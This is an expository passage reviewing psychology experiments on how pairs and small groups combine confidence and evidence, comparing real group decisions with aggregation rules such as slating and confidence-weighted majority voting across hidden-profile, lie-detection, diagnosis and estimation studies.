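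Friedemann and colleagues tested whether people who match their partner's reported confidence also change how confident they feel. In two online experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, they invented two partners, one timid and one overconfident, who were each right 80% of the time. On a third of the trials, participants could ask for an easier look at the image before giving their final answer. People who feel unsure ask for more information, so the researchers used these requests to measure private confidence.

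Participants matched their confidence ratings to their partner's in both versions of the task. In the version without feedback or joint decisions, their requests changed too, so how sure they felt seems to have changed as well. In the version with feedback and slating, only their ratings changed. People can therefore change the confidence they report without feeling any more or less sure, at least when the rating determines whose answer counts.

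The partners in these experiments were computer programs. Esmaily and colleagues, in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, also used a simulated partner and automatic slating. A partner's high confidence made people faster and more confident, but no more accurate. A reviewer objected that matching might not occur when people reach a joint decision by agreement. Blanchard and colleagues' results partly address this objection, since the ratings of pairs who talked converged without any automatic rule, but they converged within single questions and not over a long session.

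Confidence ratings can also rise over a session, which is called confidence escalation. In *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2013) looked again at the pairs that Bang and colleagues had compared with slating. Some of these pairs had talked, while others had only seen each other's ratings. Private confidence rose from each third of the 256 trials to the next, but individual sensitivity did not. Confidence was higher in the pairs who talked, though the difference was clear only in the last third. The evidence that talking made confidence rise faster was weaker (p = 0.07).

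Mahmoodi and colleagues compare this escalation of confidence to an earlier experiment in which two people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each tried to match the force they had just felt, but the force escalated. They also trained a simple learning program on the pairs' ratings. After each trial, it updated its estimate of which answer to choose for that combination of ratings. With pairs who had only seen ratings, the program beat the better partner and did about as well as the pair. With pairs who had also talked, it did no better than the better partner, and the real pairs did significantly better than the program. The more a pair's confidence had escalated, the less the program gained from combining that pair's ratings (a correlation of −0.41).

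When a simulation runs over many trials, members' private ratings can be influenced by earlier discussions, even when they are collected before each new discussion. By the end of a session, a member's private rating of 85% may partly reflect the partner's rating style or a general inflation in ratings. Real partners may learn to discount such changes, but a fixed formula takes the rating as given and overstates the group's confidence.

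### Confidence without accuracy

Older studies are often cited to show that discussion makes people more confident but not more accurate. The clearest case is three studies by Heath and Gonzalez (1995), summarised in Gonzalez's *Does interacting with others make you more confident in your judgments*. People discussed predictions about sports and dilemmas about risk, then made their final decisions alone. Their confidence rose, but their predictions did not become more accurate, and their confidence ratings became no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Even when everyone they talked to disagreed with them, people often did not change their choice or lower their confidence.

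Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people in a discussion mainly build a case for what they already think. In their third study, participants who built such a case alone also became more confident. If that conclusion is right, part of the rise in confidence after a discussion does not come from what the other person knows, and no formula that combines members' evidence will predict that part.

Sniezek and Henry (1989) asked people, alone and in groups of three, how many Americans die each year from each of 15 causes. For each estimate, participants also gave a range that they were 99% sure contained the true number. Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall, in *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, report that the groups were more accurate and gave narrower ranges. Sniezek, in *Group decision making*, describes the group judgments in this line of work as far more accurate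 and somewhat more confident. The groups were still overconfident. According to Collins, in *Group deliberation*, their ranges were too narrow by about as much as individuals' ranges, and 98% of participants thought their group's estimates were in the more accurate half.

Other comparisons have given mixed results. Allwood and colleagues describe one study in which pairs were more confident than individuals but no more accurate, and another in which pairs were less overconfident than the same people had been alone. Pairs of witnesses to an event were more accurate and more confident than single witnesses. In a study by Blanchard and colleagues, pairs' accuracy rose much more than their confidence. Whether discussion raises confidence more than accuracy seems to depend on the task. Sports results are hard to predict, so a discussion partner may have little useful knowledge to share, whereas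 on general knowledge questions two people often know different facts.

Extra confidence can hurt a pair's accuracy even when the pair has an early advantage. Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a study in which pairs started with an advantage over individuals but lost it once everyone could revise their estimates. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given more weight to outside input. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites an experiment in which overconfident pairs made more additional errors than pairs who were underconfident or well calibrated. Discussion can do the most harm when partners are confident in the same mistake.

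### Why the triads looked timid

Most of these studies found that groups were more confident than their members. Meyen and colleagues found that their triads were less confident than CWMV predicts, which is compatible with the other studies because the baseline is different. The table starts from the confidence that each member's disks justified in the coin experiment. It compares the members' average with the predictions of the fitted model (β = 0.67, γ = 0.53) and of CWMV.

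| Scenario | Average member | Fitted triad | CWMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (all agree) | 73% | 83% | 96% |
| II (one strong, two near 50%) | 59% | 61% | 75% |
| III (two against one) | 74% | 58% | 67% |
| IV (one against two) | 70% | 52% | 55% |

In Scenario I, the triad's confidence is ten percentage points higher than its average member's and thirteen points lower than CWMV's. In Scenarios III and IV, it is lower than both. Across all four scenarios, confidence is 69% for the average member, about 64% for the triad and 73% for CWMV.

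The result therefore depends largely on the mix of trials. Members have evidence for the same coin in only one of the four scenarios, whereas partners in Blanchard and colleagues' study privately agreed on roughly four questions out of five. Agreement raises confidence and disagreement lowers it, so groups that behave identically will look more confident than their members in one experiment and less confident in another.

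By a rough calculation, the talking pairs in Blanchard and colleagues' study were less confident than CWMV would predict. If every member privately reported the average confidence of 66%, CWMV would give 79% when partners agreed and 50% when they disagreed. Partners agreed on 82% of questions, so the CWMV average would be 74%. The pairs reported 69%, which is about 5 points below CWMV and 2.5 points above their members' average. Even 74% would have been too low, since the pairs were right 83% of the time, because the members' private ratings were already too low.

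The triads' sequences were independent, so shared evidence cannot justify their caution. It may justify caution in the pairs answering general-knowledge questions, who agreed far more often than the 62% expected of two independent people who are each right 74% of the time. The partners may have known the same facts, or some questions may have been easy for everyone. If they shared their knowledge, their confidence should rise less after agreement than it would if they were independent.

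Bounded summing may also succeed partly because a stake cannot go above 5. Suppose the average private stake of 2.82 stands for 72% confidence, which was the accuracy that went with it, and log odds rise in proportion to the stake. A stake of 5 then stands for 84%. Two men who agree at 4 each should be 94% confident, but neither the pair nor the summing rule can go above 84%, so the two match perfectly. On a scale that ran to 100%, a pair that stopped at 84% would look underconfident by ten points.

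The ceiling does not explain all of it. If the pairs had multiplied their summed stakes by a γ of 0.53, two partners who agreed and had each staked 2.82 alone would have staked only about 3.0 together. In fact, pairs raised their stakes by 1.3 standard deviations after agreeing. They had feedback on 156 trials, enough to learn that agreement usually meant a right answer, whereas the triads had only twelve trials to learn how far they could trust one another.

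A pair's joint rating may also differ from the partners' private ratings of the same joint answer. Suppose one partner thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right and persuades the other, who remains at 55%. Their private ratings average 67.5%, but their joint rating could be anywhere between 55% and 80%, depending on who names the number. Allwood and colleagues ran a related test with 60 pairs of students and 80 general-knowledge questions. Some pairs agreed on an answer and a rating together. In others, each partner privately rated the joint answer before the two agreed on a rating. Rating privately first made the pairs more overconfident, although Allwood and colleagues had expected private reflection to bring out doubts.

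They also noticed in their earlier studies that pairs hardly discussed the confidence rating. Most of the conversation was about the answer, and by the time partners had to give a number, it seemed to be already "in the air". A joint confidence rating may then be little more than the first number somebody says aloud, if nobody objects.

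## Shared errors, unshared facts and arguments

The formulas use only each member's answer and confidence, so they leave out any fact that one member knows and the others lack, and any proof a member could give. They also assume that members make mistakes independently, which is false when the same misleading clue has fooled everyone. In these cases, discussion can change the outcome in ways that no weighting of the private reports would predict.

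### Questions that fool most people

Koriat tested real pairs on sets of questions that included some chosen because most people get them wrong. In one experiment, 40 pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, with no time limit. They made 16 comparisons, eight that most people had got right in earlier testing and eight that most had got wrong. Partners answered alone first and then jointly, and rated their confidence both times.

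Another 40 pairs judged statements about geography as true or false, such as that Lima is west of Miami. People tend to picture South America directly below North America, but Lima is east of Miami. Koriat analysed 14 statements that most students judged correctly and seven that most got wrong. The students judged the whole set alone, then with their partner, then alone again.

The students' confidence did little to indicate which questions were misleading. They were right 33% of the time on the misleading lines, with an average confidence of 72%, and 34% of the time on the misleading statements, with an average confidence of 80%.

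Averaged over all the questions, talking made no statistically reliable difference to accuracy because two opposite effects cancelled out. Accuracy went from 57.7% alone to 57.2% together on the lines, and from 64.4% to 66.2% on geography. The table combines both experiments and compares the students' private answers with slating, which takes the more confident partner's answer, and with the pairs' joint answers.

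| Kind of question | Members alone | Slating | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 80.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Most people wrong | 33.8% | 30.8% | 24.6% |

Slating raised accuracy by about three points on the ordinary questions and lowered it by three on the misleading ones. Discussion raised it by seven points on the ordinary questions and lowered it by nine on the misleading ones. Whether discussion appears to help therefore depends on the share of misleading questions. On these figures, it would raise accuracy by about five points if one question in ten were misleading, and it would lower accuracy if more than about 43% were. Koriat considers misleading questions relatively rare in everyday life, so an experiment in which they make up a third or a half of the questions is weak evidence of how often discussion does harm.

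### Why talking went further than slating

When partners disagreed, excluding ties, they adopted the more confident one's answer in 58% of cases on the lines and 65% on geography, whereas slating always does. Greater deference to confidence therefore does not explain why the pairs went further.

In the line experiment, partners who had privately chosen the same line always kept it, so all of the change in accuracy came from the disagreements. The totals imply that pairs chose the line most students favoured in 138 of the 214 disagreements (64%). Neither partner knew which line was popular, yet popularity predicted the pair's choice slightly better than the partners' own confidence did.

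Koriat explains this by supposing that people with similar experience draw on a common pool of clues. Each person recalls only a few, answers according to the balance, and feels confident if they mostly point the same way. If 60% of the clues to a question point to the wrong answer, a person who recalls three and goes with the majority will be wrong 64.8% of the time. Two people who pool their six clues and do the same, tossing a coin if the clues split evenly, will be wrong 68.3% of the time. If 60% of the clues pointed to the right answer instead, the pair would be right 68.3% of the time.

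This model explains the direction of the change but not why discussion went further than slating. If confidence perfectly reflected the balance of each person's three clues, taking the more confident answer would also be wrong 68.3% of the time, because the larger balance decides which answer all six clues favor. The additional change implies that the ratings lost some of the information in the clues, or that talking brought up clues neither partner had thought of alone. Both are plausible, because the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and partners who disagreed on a line comparison spent 73 seconds on it, pointing out features such as an extra segment, compared with about six seconds when they agreed.

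Partners' confidence after a disagreement also suggests that they had learned something, or thought they had. When partners disagree, CWMV usually gives a joint confidence much lower than that of the more confident partner. On the lines, however, the average confidence of partners who disagreed rose from 72% in their own answers to 76% in the joint one. Partners who gave way ended up 72% confident in an answer they had first rejected. When partners had agreed from the start, their average confidence rose from 75% to 83%, below the 90% that CWMV gives for two independent people at 75%.

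Talking made people surer of the mistakes they shared. When a pair settled on the wrong answer to a misleading question, average confidence rose from 72% to 80% on the lines task and from 80% to 84% on geography. If two people each report 72% confidence in the same answer, CWMV returns 87%. The real pairs were less overconfident than that, but they were still far too confident, since an answer that both partners chose on the misleading lines was right only about one time in five.

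The error also persisted after the conversation. When the students last answered the misleading statements alone, they were right 26% of the time, compared with 34% before they had talked. Koriat notes that some answers in this experiment may have changed simply because people saw each statement more than once. On about 10% of the statements where both partners had privately given the same answer, the pair jointly chose the opposite one, which no rule could predict from their reports. Because of the repetition, these reversals are hard to interpret. Some may have come from an argument and others from second thoughts. The line experiment does not have this problem, because the pair answered each question jointly right after answering it privately.

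### Facts that only one member knows

Two reports can also be dependent because they rest partly on the same facts. Suppose three jurors are deciding whether a suspect is guilty, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the other two do not. Each incriminating fact doubles the odds of guilt, and each exonerating fact halves them.

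Each juror multiplies 2 by 2 and divides by 2, which leaves odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, for guilt. All three therefore report "guilty" at 67%. CWMV multiplies the three reports:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89% for guilt

There are only five facts in the case, however, two incriminating and three exonerating. Someone who knew all of them would calculate:

(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 × 2) = 1 to 2, or 67% for innocence

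CWMV gives the wrong verdict because it counts each of the two incriminating facts three times, once for each juror who knows it, and each exonerating fact only once. The other rules also return "guilty". Slating and averaging give guilt a probability of 67%, as does geometric pooling, which suits members who share all their evidence.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no one can identify the best option without combining the members' facts. Whether the jurors find it depends on who speaks up. The next table shows what each juror should believe after some of the exonerating facts have been shared. The last column assumes that each juror has a 40% chance of mentioning their own exonerating fact.

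| Exonerating facts mentioned | What the jurors should then believe | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three: guilty, 67% | 22% |
| One | The juror who spoke: guilty, 67%. The other two: 50% | 43% |
| Two | The two who spoke: 50%. The third: not guilty, 67% | 29% |
| Three | All three: not guilty, 67% | 6% |

A juror who mentions a fact learns nothing from doing so and still thinks the suspect guilty. At least two exonerating facts must come up before anyone favours acquittal, which happens 35% of the time on these assumptions. Each incriminating fact has a 78% chance of coming up, because three people could mention it.

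### What groups do with scattered facts

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, created a hidden profile with three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good, four neutral and four bad points. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. Some groups of four students read everything about all three candidates. In other groups, each student's sheet listed only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. In one version, every sheet also listed all of B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. Together, a group's four sheets always contained the full profiles.

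When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. When A's good points were divided among the members, 18% did (seven of 38). In each of those seven groups, at least two members had favoured A before the discussion. In the version that favoured B, discussion made the students more biased, with support for B rising from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if some members' sheets favoured B and others' favoured C, but only two of the 17 such groups that reached a decision chose A. All the students knew that their sheets might differ.

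Vote counting predicted these decisions very well. In 47 of the 56 groups, one candidate had more supporters than any other before the discussion, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. The predictions were accurate because the discussions failed, with groups making little use of the facts that would have changed their members' opinions. A simulated group could therefore match the real decisions closely without being a good model of discussion.

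The students' recall supports this reading. Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus asked them to write down everything they could remember about the candidates. When the facts were scattered, the students recalled more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion, although most had already read them. Their recall of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from each other, did not increase significantly.

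Stasser and Titus suggest two causes. A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, as with the incriminating facts in the jury example. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current choice. All three jurors start out thinking the suspect guilty, so the chance that one of them volunteers an exonerating fact may be well below 40%.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and each received a different part of the rest. The groups spent more of their discussion on the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. We would expect this from the jury example, since repeating a fact that everyone knows should not change anyone's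 odds.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to the summary in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, groups often fail to share what only one member knows and tend to keep the option that most members preferred beforehand.

How well the members know each other also matters. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. Groups of acquaintances, and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger, did best when each member held unique clues. Gruenfeld and colleagues concluded from the discussions that strangers combined opinions while acquaintances pooled information. Researchers usually test strangers, or students who barely know each other, so their experiments may favour formulas that combine opinions.

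In a hidden profile, the shared and unshared facts are designed to favour different options, whereas in many real cases they would favour the same one. Hidden profiles are useful for research because the experimenter writes the fact sheets and so knows who was given each fact. If a group rejects an option that all its members privately favoured, researchers can use a recording to see which fact came up just before the change and whether only one member had known it.

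### A correct argument against a confident majority

A member can also change the group's answer without adding any facts. Suppose Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married, Patrick is not, and we are not told whether Linda is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her.

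Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave this problem to students individually and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% solved it and could explain the answer. After discussion, 63% were in groups that gave the correct answer. Eleven of the 22 groups they analysed contained at least one member who had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted the correct answer. In four of these groups, the most confident member had been wrong. In five, one member persuaded others who had all agreed on the wrong answer.

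Every rule based on individual reports fails on some of these outcomes. If one member of a group of four gives the right answer with 80% confidence and the other three give the same wrong answer with 65% confidence, MV and CWMV both return the wrong answer, CWMV with 62% confidence. Slating gets this case right but fails when the most confident member is wrong. Three more groups found the correct answer although none of their members had given it beforehand, and no rule can return an answer that no member reported.

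Persuasion in a group might still have depended on tone of voice or status, so Trouche and colleagues also tested written arguments. They showed online participants a short argument against their own answer, with no sign of its author's confidence. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, and none of the 19 who had been right switched to the wrong one. The more confident half changed their minds about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%, a difference that could easily be chance). When the researchers reworded the problem so that the same argument was no longer valid, it persuaded only one of 26 people.

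Many people could also use the argument again, which suggests that they had understood it and not just gone along with it. Of the 55 students whose groups found the answer, 31 then solved two new problems alone. Researchers can use such follow-up problems to tell whether an argument or social pressure changed someone's answer, since a person who merely gave in would have no argument to apply to them.

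Trouche and colleagues found an exception among ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it, but on a third, only eight of 13 did. In the third problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first gain. Children who got it right perhaps could not explain what was wrong with the other answer. On this problem, groups often adopted the most confident child's answer.

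Other studies have found that confidence matters even on problems with provable answers. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that a group's only member with the right answer sometimes did not speak up if unsure of it. Trouche and colleagues point out that some people in multiple-choice studies guess the right answer and so have no argument to offer. To avoid this, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

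Koriat accepts that arguments can add to confidence, but replies that the truth wins only when someone can demonstrate it. The other members must know enough to recognise the solution, and the person who has it must be able and willing to explain it. On the misleading lines and statements, nobody could prove the right answer, and the arguments for the wrong one may have sounded convincing. Whether an answer can be proved is not a fixed property of the question, since, as Koriat remarks, the students could in principle have compared the lines with a device for measuring curves.

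These experiments suggest that arguments can move a group away from the formula in either direction, depending on whether members can check them. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that discussion helps most when members have a common goal but disagree. A formula uses only the answers and ratings, so it resembles the condition in which people could not argue.

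### Detecting lies, where votes are nearly useless

When members' private answers are barely better than guesses, they give a formula very little information. Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley examined such a case in four experiments published in 2015. According to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, participants in the first two worked alone or in groups of three, watching ten videos of people making statements and judging whether each speaker was telling the truth. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%. The third experiment used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, whose contestants lie to each other for large sums. Groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, according to Business Standard.

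Voting cannot account for a gain from 53.6% to 61.7%. If three people are each right 53.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 55.4% of the time. It would take about 17 such people to reach 61.7%. Klein and Epley also combined individual judgments into simulated groups. According to National Law Review, these did no better than individuals, and real groups did not gain their advantage by finding and following their best lie detector. Groups gained only if they conferred before reaching a conclusion, according to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*.

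Weighting the votes by confidence is unlikely to close the gap. Meyen and colleagues cite Klein and Epley's work as a case where people cannot tell how accurate their own judgments are. If people judging whether someone is lying are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, log-odds weights only add noise.

The remaining explanation is that discussion brings out observations that the individual verdicts leave out. All three members watch the same video, but one may notice a hesitation and another an implausible detail. Each might still privately conclude that the speaker is honest, because one odd detail is not enough to conclude otherwise, though the two together might be. This would be an unplanned hidden profile, in which the facts are divided by what each member noticed rather than by the experimenter.

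Groups' advantage over individuals in judging whether people are lying varies across studies. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, note that Klein and Epley's groups were better at spotting lies but not at recognising true statements. Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004), in *Individual and small group accuracy*, found the same pattern in groups of six, whose members also became more confident. Hamlin and colleagues also describe two studies in which groups did no better than individuals, one using pairs and the other using groups of three to six who judged only two speakers.

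Hamlin and colleagues then tested a version without live discussion. People read 16 descriptions of holidays, half of them invented, and judged each one. In most conditions, they saw the verdicts and written reasons of one, five, nine or 13 others before deciding again. Accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 66.6%, and the number of others made no significant difference. The others' verdicts were right about 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority of 13 would have been right 94% of the time. Either readers largely ignored the advice or the same stories fooled many of the advisers. A comparison group that saw only a summary of each story did not clearly differ (p = 0.051), so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Written reasons seem to be a weak substitute for conversation when readers cannot question them.

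### Weighing facts instead of people

The obvious remedy in the jury example is to weight the facts instead of the jurors. Hastie (2016) distinguishes two ways in which groups become more accurate. In the first, averaging members' estimates or counting their votes cancels out their errors. In the second, members pool information and reason from it to a conclusion. CWMV applied to people uses the first, but the same arithmetic works for the second if each fact is counted only once.

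With the facts listed, the calculation is the one that gave 67% for innocence. If a researcher knows only the members' reports and which facts they share, a correction gives the same result. For n members:

total log odds = sum of the members' log odds − (n − 1) × log odds of the shared facts

Each juror's log odds of guilt are ln 2, or 0.69, and the log odds from the shared facts are ln 4, or 1.39. The total is 3 × 0.69 − 2 × 1.39, or −0.69, which is a 67% probability of innocence. When members share nothing, the correction is zero and the formula reduces to CWMV, which is why CWMV worked as a standard in the coin experiment, where Meyen and colleagues gave each student different disks.

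To use the method, someone must list the facts, know who holds which, and have a likelihood ratio for each. The students in the election experiment read about good and bad points, which have no likelihood ratios. The facts must also be independent once the truth is fixed. If two witnesses heard the same rumour, the method would count it twice, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent.

Even with perfect weights, the total describes what a group should conclude, and real groups often conclude something else. In the election experiment, they found the best candidate 18% of the time. To predict a real jury's decision, a researcher would have to leave out any unshared facts that don't come up in the discussion, which requires recording it.

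A recording of the deliberation would allow a more informative test than comparing the group with CWMV alone. If the three jurors mention all their exonerating facts but still convict, they have probably combined their initial opinions, or argued for them, without using what they heard. If they mention all the facts and acquit with about 67% confidence, they have pooled the facts. If they mention only one exonerating fact and still acquit, something else persuaded them, such as an argument, a dominant member or a different view of what the facts are worth. Asking each juror privately afterwards for a verdict, a list of facts and a judgment on a similar case would help separate these possibilities.

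Listing facts helps only when members lack some of them. In the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, everyone had all the facts from the start, but most people did not think to consider both possibilities for Linda.

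## Diagnoses, estimates and forecasts

The triads that Meyen and colleagues tested were as accurate as CWMV, but they chose between two options, had separate evidence and rated their confidence on a probability scale. Doctors and forecasters rarely work under these conditions. Several studies of diagnosis and forecasting did not collect both private and joint answers from the same people, so they cannot show whether a formula predicts what a particular group decides.

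### Diagnosing in pairs

In *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams*, Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2015) asked 88 fourth-year students in Berlin, 28 working alone and 60 in pairs, to diagnose six simulated patients with breathing difficulties. For each patient, the students watched a video, ordered as many of 30 tests as they liked, and saw the results in the form a doctor would, such as X-ray images. They then chose one of 20 diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

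Students working alone correctly diagnosed 50.0% of cases, and pairs 67.8%. The two groups had done equally well on a knowledge test, and both ordered about 15 diagnostic tests per case. Pairs took two minutes longer to reach a diagnosis.

A pair is more likely than one person to include somebody who knows the answer. To see whether this explained the gain, Hautz and colleagues randomly paired the students who had worked alone and used the diagnosis of the more confident student in each pair, a method called slating. They repeated this 1,000 times. The simulated pairs were right on 56.7% of cases, 11 percentage points below the real pairs.

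The students in real pairs never gave private diagnoses, so this comparison is between the average accuracies of different people. It cannot show how often slating would have picked the diagnosis a particular pair chose.

It does show that slating cannot easily reproduce what the pairs did. Suppose two students are each right half the time and err independently. Both are then right on 25% of cases, and exactly one is right on 50%. To reach 67.8% just by choosing between their two diagnoses, a pair would have to choose correctly on 86% of the cases where only one student was right. Slating's 56.7% corresponds to choosing correctly on 63% of them. In practice some patients are harder to diagnose than others, so the students' errors overlap. If both were right on 32% of cases and exactly one on 36%, the pair would have to choose correctly almost every time.

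So either the pairs were extremely good at recognising the better diagnosis, or they sometimes found one that neither student would have given alone. Hautz and colleagues suggest that partners corrected each other's errors and filled gaps in each other's knowledge. Better tests do not seem to be the reason, because pairs ordered more relevant tests on average, but only on the cases they got wrong.

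Slating also relied on confidence ratings that differed little between right and wrong diagnoses. On a ten-point scale, students who worked alone gave an average confidence of 6.2 when they were right and 5.3 when they were wrong. In the real pairs, the partners' confidence ratings for their joint diagnosis differed by 1.8 points when it was wrong and 1.2 when it was right. A difference in confidence that remains after discussion may therefore be a sign of error, but a formula that uses only private reports cannot include it.

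Medical teams do not always outperform individuals. *Comparing the Efficacy of Individual Approaches and Team-Based Approaches* describes 25 first-year students who answered ten clinical questions alone and 25 teams of three who answered them together. The individuals averaged 7.44 points and the teams 7.52. On three questions every individual had full marks, so the teams could not improve on them. On the fourth question both averages were negative, and the teams did worse than the individuals (−0.44 against −0.08). That difference could be chance (p = 0.12), but it is in the same direction as Koriat's results on misleading questions. The reported comparison is again between different people, so it cannot be used to test a formula on any one team.

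### Estimating a quantity

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires privately estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Groups of five then tried to agree on estimates for four of the quantities, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. The analysis of group answers used the 280 groups with complete data.

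Averaging four groups' consensus estimates gave an error 49% smaller than averaging all 1,400 private estimates. Such gains do not come only from people reconsidering their answers, since the crowd's private estimates improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. But a single group's consensus was not significantly more accurate than the average of five private estimates.

The two findings are compatible because both bias and scatter contribute to errors in estimates. Averaging many groups reduces scatter, which is the variation between groups, but does not remove bias, which is an error they share, such as a tendency to guess too low. Navajas and colleagues found that consensus estimates were less biased than the simple averages of the same groups' private estimates, but that discussion increased the scatter between groups.

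Suppose, using invented numbers, that simple averages have a bias of 3 units and a scatter of 4, while consensus estimates have a bias of 1.5 and a scatter of 4.8. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the squared scatter. For one group, it is 25.0 for the simple average and 25.3 for the consensus, so discussion appears not to help. Averaging across four groups divides the squared scatter by four, which reduces the errors to 13.0 for the simple average and 8.0 for the consensus.

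Navajas and colleagues then compared the consensus estimates with the results of seven rules, to test whether the groups had simply used a better formula than the mean. The table applies each rule to an invented group whose members estimate the Eiffel Tower's height at 150, 250, 300, 400 and 900 metres, with confidence ratings of 3, 8, 4, 5 and 6.

| Rule | How it treats the five private estimates | Result |
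|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gives each the same weight | 400 m |
| Median | Takes the middle one | 300 m |
| Soft median | Gives the middle one half the weight and its two neighbours a quarter each | 313 m |
| Robust average | Drops any that are more than four orders of magnitude from the mean, then averages | 400 m |
| Confidence-weighted average | Weights each by its confidence rating | 425 m |
| Expert rule | Takes the most confident member's estimate | 250 m |
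| Resistance to influence | Gives more weight to members who later changed their estimates less | about 300 m, if only the middle member held firm |

On average across 100 randomly chosen groups, the real consensus estimates were more accurate than the output of every rule, even though Navajas and colleagues had set an adjustable number in two of the rules to the value that made each most accurate. The resistance rule also used the estimates that people gave after the discussion, so it was not a forecast of the group's answer.

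This is good evidence that the groups' accuracy came from something other than these formulas. It is weaker evidence about what any one group did, because the comparison used averages over many groups. The median could have come close to most groups' answers and still have lost overall because a few groups worked out a much better one. The confidence-weighted average also differs from CWMV, because it weights each estimate by a rating from 0 to 10 that has no fixed relation to the chance of being right or to the size of the likely error.

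### Trading numbers or working it out

Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 20 groups of five students and asked them afterwards how they had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7. They gave following the people who sounded most confident 6.0 to 6.9, depending on the question, following those who had reported the highest confidence beforehand 4.6 to 5.2, and averaging 3.5 to 5.0. If the students remembered correctly, spoken confidence mattered more than the private ratings that a formula uses. But people may prefer to remember reasoning together over copying someone, so recordings of the discussions are better evidence.

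In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) had 125 groups of four discuss similar questions in text chatrooms and kept the conversations. On a scale that made the questions comparable, the consensus estimates had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of the same members' private estimates. Even single groups gained from discussion in this study, perhaps because they had five minutes per question instead of one.

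The paper contrasts two ways a group might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower. Suppose the members' private estimates are 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. They could drop the two extremes and average the rest, which gives 350 metres. Or they could compare the tower to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, which also gives 350. A formula can reproduce the first method because it uses only the private estimates, but the group could use the second without anyone mentioning a private estimate.

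Ten raters read the conversations and scored how far each group had broken the problem into parts or combined its members' numbers. Groups that used the first method more tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.20), and groups that used the second more tended to have larger ones (0.16). Both correlations are weak, but the members of the two kinds of group had been equally accurate before they talked, so better members do not explain the difference.

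In a second experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 30 groups to break the problem into parts and 30 to share and combine their initial estimates. The groups that broke it into parts were more accurate, though the difference was modest (p = 0.04). In a third experiment, people who used this method alone improved, but people who used it in groups of four improved more.

A formula may therefore model some groups reasonably well and others poorly, even when they answer the same question. The experiment does not show which formula, if any, the number-sharing groups followed, because the instructions let them combine their estimates however they liked.

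### When confident members are also accurate

Discussion helped less reliably in a larger set of groups. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams estimated distances, historical dates, stock prices and other quantities. They compared each team's accuracy with that of the average of its members' independent answers. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make them more accurate, but it sometimes made them less accurate.

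The result depended on what Silver and colleagues call collective calibration, meaning that the more accurate members of a group are also the more confident ones. This differs from the calibration that CWMV needs. If three people are right on 50%, 60% and 70% of questions and report 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, they are all overconfident, but the group is collectively calibrated because their confidence rises with their accuracy.

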